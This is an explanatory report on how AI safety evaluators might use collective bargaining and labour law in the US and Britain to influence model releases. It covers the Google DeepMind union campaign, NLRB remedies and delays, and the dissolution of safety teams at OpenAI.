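Unions have negotiated AI clauses mostly with companies that use AI rather than develop it. They are still relevant, because bringing an AI system into a newsroom or studio is also a decision about when and how to deploy a model. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms by July 2026. A contract at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, requires management to notify the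 union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools. CJR reported in 2025 that ABC News management must give advance notice of AI systems, negotiate over their impact and meet the union twice a year. Management also promised not to lay off current staff because of generative AI.

The closest example of a union reversing a release is at Politico. Its journalists' contract required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect their jobs, as well as human oversight when AI was used to gather news. Management introduced tools that made errors, the union took the dispute to arbitration, and Axios reports that management then dismantled the tools. The union won because the company had not followed the process it had promised. The journalists had no general veto over what Politico published.

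Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* draws a similar lesson from agreements in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania. It concludes from the Italian case that unions may not be able to stop an AI tool but can secure a role in governing its use.

The precedents have limits. Journalists and writers were defending their own work, and the employers had their own reasons to sign. The writers' 2023 contract also followed a strike of almost five months. Nor does a clause in another employer's contract make a subject mandatory. In *Fibreboard*, the majority treated the many existing contracts on subcontracting as evidence that the subject suited bargaining, but Stewart objected that employers may have discussed it because they found it useful, even though they could have refused. Still, in the 1981 ruling, the Court counted the rarity of union participation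 in closure decisions against mandatory bargaining. If a few developers voluntarily signed release clauses, later unions would have a slightly better legal argument.

### Redrafting a veto

Safety staff might well start by proposing a clause that says "no model ships without the safety unit's consent". An American developer could refuse to discuss it because it concerns the product and gives the union control over a management decision.

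A fixed testing period would carry less risk of the union's members being legally classified as managers, but it would still restrict the release. To make the developer discuss it, the union would have to rewrite the demand to be about its members' own work.

Suppose a developer has twelve evaluators, each of whom can do 35 hours of testing a week. Its standard tests for a major model take 840 hours, so the team needs two weeks. The union asks for a clause limiting assigned testing to 35 hours a week per person, with voluntary overtime at a higher rate. If management wants the full set of tests in one week, it needs twice as many evaluators or a lot of overtime. If it cuts the tests in half, it can still launch after a week, but a second clause lets the evaluators keep their names off any report that describes the testing as complete.

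The table shows one possible redraft. The middle column is a prediction based on the precedents, because the NLRB has not ruled on such clauses at an AI developer.

| Proposed term | Would an American developer have to discuss it? | How the developer could still release the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator has at most 35 hours of assigned testing a week | Very likely | Add staff, pay for overtime or run fewer tests |
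| The company gives ten working days' notice of launches that change evaluators' hours or duties | Probably, as part of effects bargaining | Give notice and proceed |
| Evaluators may decline tests they cannot complete to the written standard, without penalty | Probably | Assign someone else |
| Nobody has to sign a report they believe is false or incomplete | Probably | Have a manager sign it |
| The company pays evaluators' legal costs for work done in good faith | Probably | Pay the costs |
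| A neutral arbitrator decides disputes over these terms within 48 hours and can award pay or extra working time | Probably | Pay the award, or give the evaluators more time |

The developer can get around every one of these terms, which is largely why it would have to discuss them. But getting around them costs money or leaves a record. A manager who signs a safety report after five evaluators have declined to sign it takes personal responsibility for it, and would have to explain that decision if the model then caused harm.

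The NLRB looks at what a clause does as well as how it is worded. If the union demanded so many testing hours that no launch could meet its date, the developer could argue that the workload clause was a disguised veto. The union should be able to justify its figures from past evaluations. It could also offer the original consent clause separately as an optional term, perhaps in exchange for a smaller pay rise, and withdraw it if the developer refuses.

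Even on a mandatory subject, an American employer may impose its final offer after a genuine impasse. A developer could then impose a limit of 50 hours where the union had asked for 35.

### If the developer refuses

The threat of a strike ultimately backs a union's demands. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *First National Maintenance* that an employer that rejects a union's position on a mandatory subject must face a possible strike. A union cannot lawfully strike over a permissive subject. If it strikes to force a developer to accept a veto over releases, it breaks its own duty to bargain, and the strikers can lose the NLRA's protection against dismissal.

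Strikers who do have that protection can still be replaced. *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938) arose from a strike by telegraph operators in San Francisco, during which the company brought in staff from other offices. When the strike failed, the company refused to take back several active union members. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, but added that an employer may fill strikers' jobs to keep its business running and need not dismiss the replacements afterwards. Under later rulings, replaced strikers have a right to return when suitable jobs open up. An evaluator whose access, projects and team have gone to someone else could wait a long time for such an opening.

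An employer may not, however, permanently replace workers who strike in response to its unfair labor practice, and it must generally take them back when they offer to return. This gives the redrafted terms a second advantage. If the developer unlawfully refused to discuss evaluators' workloads and they struck because of it, they could expect to return to their jobs. They would not have this protection if they struck over its refusal to discuss the veto, because that refusal would be lawful. Most American union contracts also ban strikes while they run. Evaluators under such a contract usually could not walk out just before a launch without breaking it, and would have to rely on arbitration instead.

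In Britain, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* protects a strike only if the dispute relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms and conditions of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. These matters go beyond pay, hours and holidays, so a union may be able to strike over workloads even though the CAC cannot order the employer to negotiate about them. But a strike called only to stop a dangerous launch would probably not qualify, and the developer could ask a court to halt it.

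*British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, a 1977 Court of Appeal case, shows how much the wording of a demand can matter. BBC staff who opposed apartheid threatened not to transmit football's Cup Final to a satellite that could relay it to viewers in South Africa. The court did not regard this as a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a clause excusing its members from broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused. AI evaluators could similarly ask for a clause excusing them from work on models that fail agreed tests.

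That approach is less certain now than in 1977. The law then required only that a dispute be connected with employment matters, and Parliament has since tightened it. In *Universe Tankships*, Lord Cross also warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment merely by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into employment contracts.

A more recent ruling helps employees who object to their own assignments. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom the school had excluded but had to take back after an appeal. As Thompsons' *P v NASUWT (House of Lords)* explains, the employers' side argued that a dispute over one particular instruction did not concern terms and conditions. The House of Lords disagreed in 2003, because the dispute was about the job the teachers had to do. Evaluators who refused to certify a particular model would have a similar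 argument, provided their main complaint was about what the company required of them.

The teachers' action did not keep the pupil out of school. Supply teachers taught him separately, as Thompsons' *P v NASUWT (Court of Appeal, 9 May 2001)* records. A developer could similarly use outside evaluators, especially if it had time to prepare. British unions must hold a ballot and then give ten days' notice of a strike, but since February 2026 a successful ballot has been valid for twelve months. A safety union could therefore ballot its members over workloads or the right to refuse assignments well before a launch. Once the launch date was set, it would need to give only ten days' notice before taking lawful action.

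## What happened when Google DeepMind's London staff sought a union?

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind's London staff had no recognised union, but their application for recognition was pending before the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). Their campaign began with objections to military customers and has hardly addressed release safety. It still matters to safety staff elsewhere because it is taking researchers at a leading AI developer through the British recognition procedure.

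### From military contracts to the CAC

In 2018 Google employees, without a union, protested and got the company to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed from its ethics guidelines a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. The push for a union began then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite an open letter against the deal signed by about 600 employees. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that their influence over such decisions had waned.

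Private lobbying was no more successful. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recalls sending a proposal to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. It stalled there until Google signed, although senior managers had insisted the company wouldn't. Most evaluators could not expect their proposals to reach senior policy staff.

Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind then voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition, Fortune (2026) reported on 5 May. Google replied that its wider staff had not voted. That was a fair point, since union members are more likely than other staff to want recognition.

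Also on 5 May, staff asked management to recognise the CWU and Unite, a large general union, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). An employer has ten working days to answer such a request. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates Google's letter to 19 May, probably the last day allowed. The company told reporters it had declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" but would meet the unions through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The CWU welcomed the offer, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

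Google's offer of talks also delayed any process that could force recognition, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted. A union can apply to the CAC straight away if an employer refuses recognition outright, but an offer to negotiate opens a window of 20 working days, which the two sides can extend. Without an extension, the window would have closed in mid-June. The unions applied to the CAC on 12 November.

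John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to staff who didn't, and had acted in good faith throughout. Companies usually send labour relations staff to talks about recognition, but those staff could not have decided which governments Google sells to, the issue the organisers most wanted to discuss.

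The same two unions had already run a broader and more conventional campaign among Google's British staff. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about performance reviews and pay as the grievances behind it, but not military work. That campaign also reached the CAC, which in November 2025 published *CAC Outcome* (2025) on a joint application concerning Google UK Limited. Six months later the unions were asking for recognition at DeepMind alone.

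### What the unions have to prove

A union can use the statutory procedure only if it is independent and the employer has at least 21 workers. Both conditions are easy to meet here. The harder tests concern support among the staff, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 relaxed two of them. The last column of the table assumes a bargaining unit of 1,000 people.

| Stage | Before the 2025 Act | Now | In a unit of 1,000 |
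|---|---|---|---|
| The CAC accepts the application | At least 10% of the unit belong to the union, and a majority would probably favour recognition | At least 10% belong to the union | 100 members |
| The CAC grants recognition without a ballot | More than half belong to the union, and the CAC sees no special reason for a vote | No change | 501 members |
| The union wins a ballot | A majority of those voting, who must also make up at least 40% of the unit | A majority of those voting | If 500 people vote, 251 in favour, where the union once needed 400 |

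The 2025 Act also allows ministers to lower the membership test from 10 per cent to as little as 2 per cent.

The last row matters most at a company like Google DeepMind, where many people may have no strong view on unions. Under the old rule, not voting in effect counted as a no. If half the unit voted, the union needed 80 per cent of the votes. Now it would need only one more vote than the other side. Employers can reasonably object that, at that turnout, a quarter of the staff could decide who negotiates for everyone. The organisers seem to take this objection seriously, since two of them told the journalist Ariella Steinhorn that they hope more than half of their colleagues will vote.

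Once the CAC accepts the application, the union and the employer normally have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they fail, a CAC panel decides. An independent person then runs the ballot, and the two sides share the cost. A union that loses generally has to wait three years before applying again for the same group, so the organisers have good reason not to rush into a vote they might lose.

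There is no report that the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) had accepted the DeepMind application by early December, and no reported date for a ballot. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that staff would vote "soon". Her newsletter belongs to the Worker Agency, a pro-labour communications firm, and may be optimistic about timing. The law gives the CAC ten working days to decide whether to accept an application, but it can extend that period and often does. In a 2026 case involving Dales Marine Services in Aberdeen, the employer responded on 30 April and the CAC accepted the application on 10 June. The two sides then failed to agree on the bargaining unit, so a further ruling was needed. At a similar pace, the CAC would accept the DeepMind application around the end of the year, and staff would vote some time in 2027.

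### A thousand people or twelve hundred?

Reports differ on the size of the bargaining unit. WIRED, which saw the application, put it at roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", and the CWU spoke in May of more than 1,000 workers. Steinhorn writes that the union would negotiate for 1,200 employees, but also gives that figure for the whole London office. The most likely explanation is that about 1,200 people work there and about 1,000 of them hold the jobs named in the application. Rounding, or hiring between May and December, could also explain the difference. The unit's actual size depends on what Google and the unions agree or what the CAC decides.

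For safety staff, the wording matters more than the number. An evaluator who tests Gemini, Google's main family of models, before launch might count as having a product-focused role, while a researcher who studies how future systems could deceive their developers might not, although both could advise on a release.

Some safety staff may already have left the bargaining unit without changing jobs. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The organisation, which supports whistleblowers, reported fears that the team would lose access and independence. Any team members who work in London would probably also fall outside a bargaining unit drawn around DeepMind. Nothing suggests that Google moved the team to weaken the union.

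### Prospect gets through the door

In early November, shortly before the application, Google reached an agreement with a third union, Prospect, which represents engineers, scientists and other specialists. Kelly (2026) reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that the union can now speak to Google workers across Britain about the benefits of joining. Stan (2026) writes in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that the agreement covers Google's offices, including the one at King's Cross in London.

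Google signed its access agreement with Prospect just after a new right of access took effect at the end of October. An independent union may now ask an employer for access to its workers, in person or online, to recruit and organise them. If the employer refuses or the talks fail, the union can ask the CAC to set the terms. A union can now gain access to a workplace long before it has enough members to apply for recognition. Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect* overstates the change when it describes the new rights as letting unions communicate with non-members for the first time. Unions could always hand out leaflets in the street, and the recognition procedure already gave them access to staff before a ballot.

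Early access would be useful to a small group of evaluators, who may not know which of their colleagues share their worries. It would also help a union answer the employer. In the Wikimedia dispute, the employer, Safeguard, emailed all British staff its own account of the recognition talks. Wiki Workers United called the email misleading and replied four days later on its website, where it had to rely on people visiting the page. DeepMind's organisers could write to colleagues themselves, and on the day of the application they emailed all British staff to urge them to vote.

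The agreement does not oblige Google to negotiate with Prospect. A third union could in principle harm the other two, because the CAC cannot accept an application for workers whom another independent union already represents in bargaining. In 2005 the Court of Appeal upheld the rejection of an application by the National Union of Journalists on this ground, although the rival union had at most one member in the department concerned. There is no sign that Google plans to recognise Prospect, and Prospect would have reason to refuse, since all three unions belong to the same national federation, which discourages its members from competing for recognition.

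### The demands, and what Google says it must discuss

In May the staff demanded that Google stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and allow workers to refuse projects on moral grounds. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* also lists stronger protection for whistleblowers. In an email of 12 November, the organisers described the aim more broadly as "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". That phrase could cover release decisions, though none of the listed demands mentions them.

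Google reportedly argues that the law lets staff negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which contracts the company signs or which technologies they work on. The CAC can compel bargaining only on those three subjects, though Google could agree to discuss more. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which comes from the broader campaign, also asks for bargaining only on "Pay, hours & holidays".

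So the staff could win the ballot and still have no legal right to raise most of what they organised for. Their best prospect is probably the right to refuse projects, which, like an evaluator's right to decline a test, would leave the company free to give the work to someone else. Steinhorn reports that the organisers want it to cover technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Google would still want to know who decides whether a project falls into either category. It would also worry that engineers could decline most of their work if the right covered anything with a possible military use, since the same improvement to Gemini may serve both a hospital and an army.

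Google would find it much harder to give up the military contracts. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar deals with the Pentagon by May. Fortune reported that only Anthropic had refused, and that the Pentagon had responded by ordering the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic was challenging part of this in court. Google would therefore risk far more than the value of one contract by giving way, and a union of a thousand people in London would need a great deal of leverage to outweigh that risk. Some members believe their scarce skills give them that leverage.

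### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. During maternity leave she learned more about Project Nimbus, the contract with Israel that prompted the 2024 sit-ins at Google. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking how they could "do AI for good" without even talking about Nimbus. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) tells the story from interviews with her.

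Liguori also took part in the union drive. After the Pentagon deal in April 2026 she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and on 20 October she resigned. In her resignation letter she also objected to releases, calling the race to deploy agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, "a terrible idea". Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, therefore slightly overstates the difference when contrasting her with the researchers who had left AI companies over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

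Her contract barred her from disparaging Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to the BBC anyway. Breese reports that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but saw a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies as a different kind of risk. Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them. One of them told the *Washington Post* that even if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

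Google made concessions in stages. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson said that the ban in new contracts no longer applied after employment ended, and pointed to internal channels for safety concerns. Existing contracts did not change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) explains that staff wanted the clause removed from those too, rather than relying on a statement from management. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the company was considering amending the existing contracts as well.

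The staff were right to press for an amendment, because a later executive could decide not to honor the assurance, and it covered only people who had left. British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure, so the clause could not have stopped an evaluator from properly reporting a probable danger to a regulator. But whistleblowing law may not protect opinions, such as a former evaluator telling a newspaper that Google tests its models too hastily, and safety staff are likely to have many more opinions of that kind than reportable facts.

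Britain's list of compulsory bargaining topics covers only pay, hours and holidays, so Google could refuse to discuss the clause with a union that the CAC had ordered it to recognise, even though the clause is a written term of the employment contract. An American employer would very likely have to bargain over the same term.

Liguori and her former colleagues obtained changes within about two weeks of her resignation, while the unions had spent six months seeking recognition without getting it. This is only weak evidence that publicity works better than organising, because the changes required little of Google and left the military contracts in place. Liguori also had to give up her job and risk a lawsuit to bring them about. Some employees told Steinhorn that the bad press had made management more cautious with the organisers, so her resignation may have helped the unions too.

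### What the vote could tell safety staff

A ballot at Google DeepMind would show whether well-paid AI researchers will vote for a union on ethical grounds. The usual explanation for the weakness of unions in technology is that good salaries and shares leave staff with little to organise about. A clear win would also give staff at other developers in Britain a procedure to copy, and the organisers have said they hope employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will do so.

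It would reveal much less about release decisions. The dispute is over who may use Google's models and for what, and the staff would object to some of those uses however well the models had performed in testing. They can learn about a military contract from the newspapers, argue about it for months and demand that Google cancel it. Evaluators who doubt that a new model is safe may have only a week to object, and their evidence is usually confidential. Staff who voted for the union because of Gaza also might not want to delay the release of the next Gemini model.

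The result of any later negotiations would be more informative than the vote. If Google agreed to a right to refuse projects, evaluators could ask for a similar right, such as refusing to sign off a model they had not been able to test. If Google limited the talks to pay, hours and holidays, safety staff elsewhere in Britain would learn that they could win union recognition without getting a say over releases.

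A closer test of collective bargaining over AI safety may come from the United States. One current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at American developers worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about contracts with war departments, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there. The same person said that some Anthropic employees were coming round to organising, partly because they worried that the company's governance could concentrate power.

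## Where does enforcement fail for a small workforce with few employers?

An American developer that unlawfully dismisses its evaluators will probably pay little, and long after it has released the model. British tribunals can award more, but they are slow too. Both systems also work better for a large workforce with many possible employers than for a dozen specialists who could do their job at only a handful of companies.

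### What an unlawful dismissal costs an American developer

The NLRB can order a developer to reinstate a dismissed evaluator and pay the lost wages, minus whatever the evaluator earned elsewhere in the meantime. It cannot fine the company, because the Supreme Court held in 1938 that the Board's powers are remedial, not punitive. The evaluator cannot sue under the NLRA either. Only the Board's general counsel can bring the case, and courts will not review a decision not to bring it.

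Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year and holds $1.2 million in unvested shares, of which $100,000 vests every three months. The developer unlawfully fires the evaluator, who finds a new job three months later, and the Board orders reinstatement two years after the firing. Over that time the old job would have paid $600,000 in salary and $800,000 in shares, or $1.4 million in all. The table shows what the developer would owe, excluding interest and job search costs.

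| What happens to the evaluator | First three months | Next 21 months | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job with the same salary and equivalent shares | $175,000 | $0 | $175,000 |
| New job with the same salary but no shares | $175,000 | $700,000 | $875,000 |
| New job as in the first row, but the Board does not count shares | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| No dismissal, only a transfer to another team on the same terms | $0 | $0 | $0 |

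The Board calculates the loss separately for each quarter, so a better-paid new job would not cancel what the evaluator lost while unemployed. It generally counts benefits as well as wages, and the evaluator would have a good argument that benefits include shares due to vest. But shares in a private company have no market price, so the developer could contest their value in a separate hearing about the amount.

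If another developer matches the evaluator's old package, the first developer pays an eighth of what the evaluator would have earned in the job. Dismissal therefore costs the developer less when the evaluator can easily find another job. The payment is reasonable compensation for about three months' lost income, but it is a weak deterrent. If the developer fired all six evaluators who had asked for a two-week delay, it would owe about $1.05 million. If it expected the new model to earn $1 million a day, the delay would have cost it $14 million.

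Legal fees, bad press and angry colleagues could easily cost the developer more than the back pay. The offer of reinstatement also has value, although most workers turn it down. In this example, a worker who turned it down would give up the last $400,000 of the old shares. Nationwide, the NLRB recovered about $64 million for employees in the fiscal year to September 2025, and employers offered 854 people their jobs back.

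### Wider losses and faster reinstatement

In *Thryv* (2022), the Board began ordering employers to compensate workers for other direct or foreseeable financial harm. HR Law Watch (2025), a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, lists examples such as credit card late fees, child care costs and penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early. A dismissed safety engineer might claim an immigration lawyer's fees. That would somewhat increase what the employer owes, but the award would still be compensation, not a penalty.

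Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Board may do this. Three limit the Board to restoring the worker's previous position, typically through reinstatement and back pay, according to Littler's *Thryv Remedies Supreme Court Review Sought*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allows the wider awards. It upheld one against Macy's, which had locked out union workers for several years. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on 15 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top US Court Turns Aside Macy’s Case on Expanded NLRB Remedies* (2026).

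A developer in San Francisco may be able to avoid the wider rule, because the NLRA lets an employer appeal in any circuit where it does business. A developer with customers or data centres in Texas could try the Fifth Circuit, which rejects *Thryv*. The dispute may not last long. The Board's acting general counsel told regional offices in 2025 not to seek these awards, and HR Law Watch expects the Board's Republican majority to try to overturn *Thryv*.

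Getting evaluators back to work quickly would help them more than a larger award. Section 10(j) of the NLRA allows the Board to ask a federal judge for a temporary order reinstating workers while their case proceeds. *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) made these orders harder to get. In February 2022, Starbucks fired seven workers in Memphis, Tennessee, after they let a television crew into their closed store to talk about their union campaign. A judge ordered their reinstatement that August. To get that order, the Board had to show only reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law and that an order would be "just and proper".

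The Supreme Court ruled that this test was too lenient. The Board must now meet the usual test for an injunction by showing that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order. The Board often argues that firing organisers frightens their colleagues and can kill a campaign before the Board rules. That argument would be stronger for six evaluators fired while forming a union than for six fired for wanting two more weeks. Releasing a dangerous model might do irreparable harm to the public, but a judge might give that harm little weight because preventing it is not the NLRA's purpose. The Memphis workers waited six months even under the easier test.

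### The condition of the NLRB

The Board could not decide cases for most of 2025. It needs three members for a quorum, and President Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox that January left it with two. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the Board regained its quorum on 18 December 2025, when the Senate confirmed two new members, who took office on 7 January. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican and gave the only Democrat another term, so the Board has a quorum in December 2026.

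The Board decided 86 contested cases in the 2025 financial year, compared with the 259 that the NLRB reported for the year before. The median age of pending cases rose from 154 days to 245 by the end of that year, according to McNees' *NLRB 2025 Year End Review*. The Board's chairman has since told Congress that its members cut their pending cases from 591 in January to 387 by the end of May (Murphy, 2026, *Statement of James R. Murphy, Chairman, National Labor Relations Board*).

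Most charges never reach the Board's members. They begin in regional offices, and Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says* reported that more than 17,000 investigations were open there in early 2026, 10,000 of them over six months old. LRI Online's *NLRB Backlog Report* (2026) puts the median age of a charge at settlement at 657 days, up from 279 before 2021. LRI, a consultancy that works for employers, blames the enforcement policy of Jennifer Abruzzo, the general counsel under President Biden. Abruzzo expected the loss of judges and senior staff to slow the Board down even with a quorum, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Staff Exodus Hinders Board From Digging Out of Backlog*. Her enforcement policy and the staff losses may both have contributed to the delays.

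The 657 days partly reflect the clearing of old cases, so a new charge might settle sooner. The NLRB says it resolved 60 per cent of charges with merit within a year. But a developer that contests every stage can make a case last far longer, so the two years in the example may be too short.

Getting a charge investigated may also have become harder. Moore and Thomas (2026), in *The NLRB’s Backlog Leads to Change in Unfair Labor Practice Charge Process*, explain that regional offices may now dismiss a charge without investigating it if the worker does not supply initial evidence. Evaluators can describe what happened, but they usually lose access to their messages and test records on the day they are fired. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, found that the Board was much more likely to dismiss unions' charges against employers between January 2025 and April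 2026 than in 2024. That could reflect weaker charges, stricter procedures or less sympathetic officials.

The case of the SpaceX engineers fired over their open letter shows how much an employer can gain from delay. The NLRB's docket, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, records a charge filed in California on 16 November 2022. *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*, by Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, describes what followed. The Board's regional office issued a complaint in January 2024. SpaceX sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that the Board was unconstitutional because the law protected its members and judges from dismissal by the president. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld orders halting the Board's proceedings.

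The regional director then dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in February 2026, and the general counsel's office rejected an appeal on 26 May, according to the docket. After three and a half years, nobody had ruled on whether SpaceX was entitled to fire the engineers. In June the Fifth Circuit dismissed the company's remaining appeal because the underlying charges had been dismissed (Mealey's, *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision*, 2026).

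The Supreme Court has since accepted much of the constitutional argument, though in a case about another agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* (2026) predicted that NLRB members would lose their protection too. On 19 October the Court declined to hear Wilcox's appeal, leaving in place a lower court's ruling that Trump had lawfully fired her (Kruzel, *US Supreme Court will not review Trump’s firing of labor board member*, 2026).

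As a result, as of December 2026 the president can in practice replace Board members whose decisions he dislikes. A president who wanted American developers to release models quickly could remove members who ruled against a developer, and one who worried about AI could remove members who ruled in a developer's favor, so safety staff can't plan around how the Board will rule.

The Board members' loss of job protection may make it easier for the Board to pursue cases in Texas. The Board's judges, who hear cases first, still have some job protection. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Law Gap Remains in Fifth Circuit Until High Court Rules* explains that the case against the judges' protection depended largely on the members above them being protected too. Now that the members are not, employers have a weaker argument for halting proceedings. But whether the judges' protection is lawful remains an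 open question, and a developer could still try to use it to delay a case.

### British tribunals

A dismissed evaluator in Britain can bring a claim without waiting for an official to take it up. Tribunals rarely order reinstatement and usually award money instead. For ordinary unfair dismissal, the law limits compensation for lost earnings to a year's pay or roughly £120,000, whichever is lower, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to remove that limit in January 2027. Whistleblowing awards already have no limit and can include lost shares, but the evaluator must still look for work, and tribunals deduct what any new job pays.

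The wait in England can be as long as in the United States. In 2025 some English tribunals were scheduling multi-day hearings for 2027. Shorter qualifying periods for unfair dismissal claims will probably add to the queue.

Britain offers one fast remedy, interim relief. An employee who claims that the employer dismissed them for union activity or whistleblowing can apply within seven days. If the tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to keep paying the employee until the full hearing, and the employee keeps the money even if the claim later fails. "Likely" means considerably more than an even chance, and evaluators would have to meet that standard within days, before seeing the company's internal messages. Even when interim relief succeeds, the employer can keep the evaluator out of the office as long as it keeps paying.

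### When the whole team is a dozen people

It is hard to complain anonymously in a small workforce. If only two people ran the test that a model failed, management can narrow the source of an unsigned report about the failure to those two. Secret ballots have a similar weakness. American employers don't see who has signed union cards, but if all ten members of a unit vote for the union, management knows how each of them voted.

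Small numbers also weaken the evidence about an employer's motive. Suppose 50 of a warehouse's 500 workers sign a petition, and the company then dismisses 20 people, 12 of whom had signed. If it had chosen the 20 at random, the chance of dismissing at least 12 signatories would be less than one in a million. But if three of six evaluators sign a letter and the developer dismisses two people, both signatories, a random choice would produce that result one time in five. If all six had signed, there would be nobody to compare them with. Under the *Wright Line* test, the evaluators could still rely on timing and internal messages, but not on a statistical pattern in who was dismissed.

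Some protections do not apply to small groups. The American law requiring 60 days' notice of mass layoffs generally applies only when at least 50 jobs are cut at one site. In Britain, employers must consult staff representatives about redundancies only when they propose 20 or more within 90 days. A developer could close a twelve-person evaluation team without triggering either requirement.

A developer could also dissolve its team of evaluators and move the members elsewhere. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that an employer may not close part of its business to discourage union activity in the rest. A developer that broke up the team to frighten other engineers away from a union would probably violate the NLRA, but the Board would have to prove that purpose. If the developer broke up the team because its warnings were inconvenient, the NLRA might not apply.

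OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI spread its work across other research groups. That October, when Miles Brundage left, OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people, made its leader chief futurist and reassigned the others. OpenAI denies a later report that it also disbanded its preparedness team.

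Nothing public shows that OpenAI did any of this to punish objectors. When Leike left, he complained that safety had taken second place to products, not that anyone had been retaliated against. Safety specialists may be more useful working beside the engineers who build a model, and a team can lose its purpose when its leader leaves. But a developer that wanted to silence a troublesome team could take the same steps and give the same explanations. Team members who kept their pay would have no lost wages to recover, which puts them in the last row of the table.

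### The next employer

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an evaluator who loses a job at one of them may need to impress people who know their old manager. An employer can blacklist someone without telling them or writing anything down.

In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uncovered a secret blacklist of 3,213 construction workers that building companies had paid to consult. Some of the files recorded that a worker had raised safety concerns. Regulations have banned blacklists of union members and activists since 2010, but a hiring manager at an AI developer could learn much the same about an applicant from an open letter or a phone call.

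The NLRA, like Convention No. 98, forbids employers to reject applicants for union activity, but it does not forbid them to reject applicants who seem likely to slow down releases. Even in a case about union activity, the Board must show that the company was hiring, that the applicant was suitable, and that hostility to the union contributed to the rejection.

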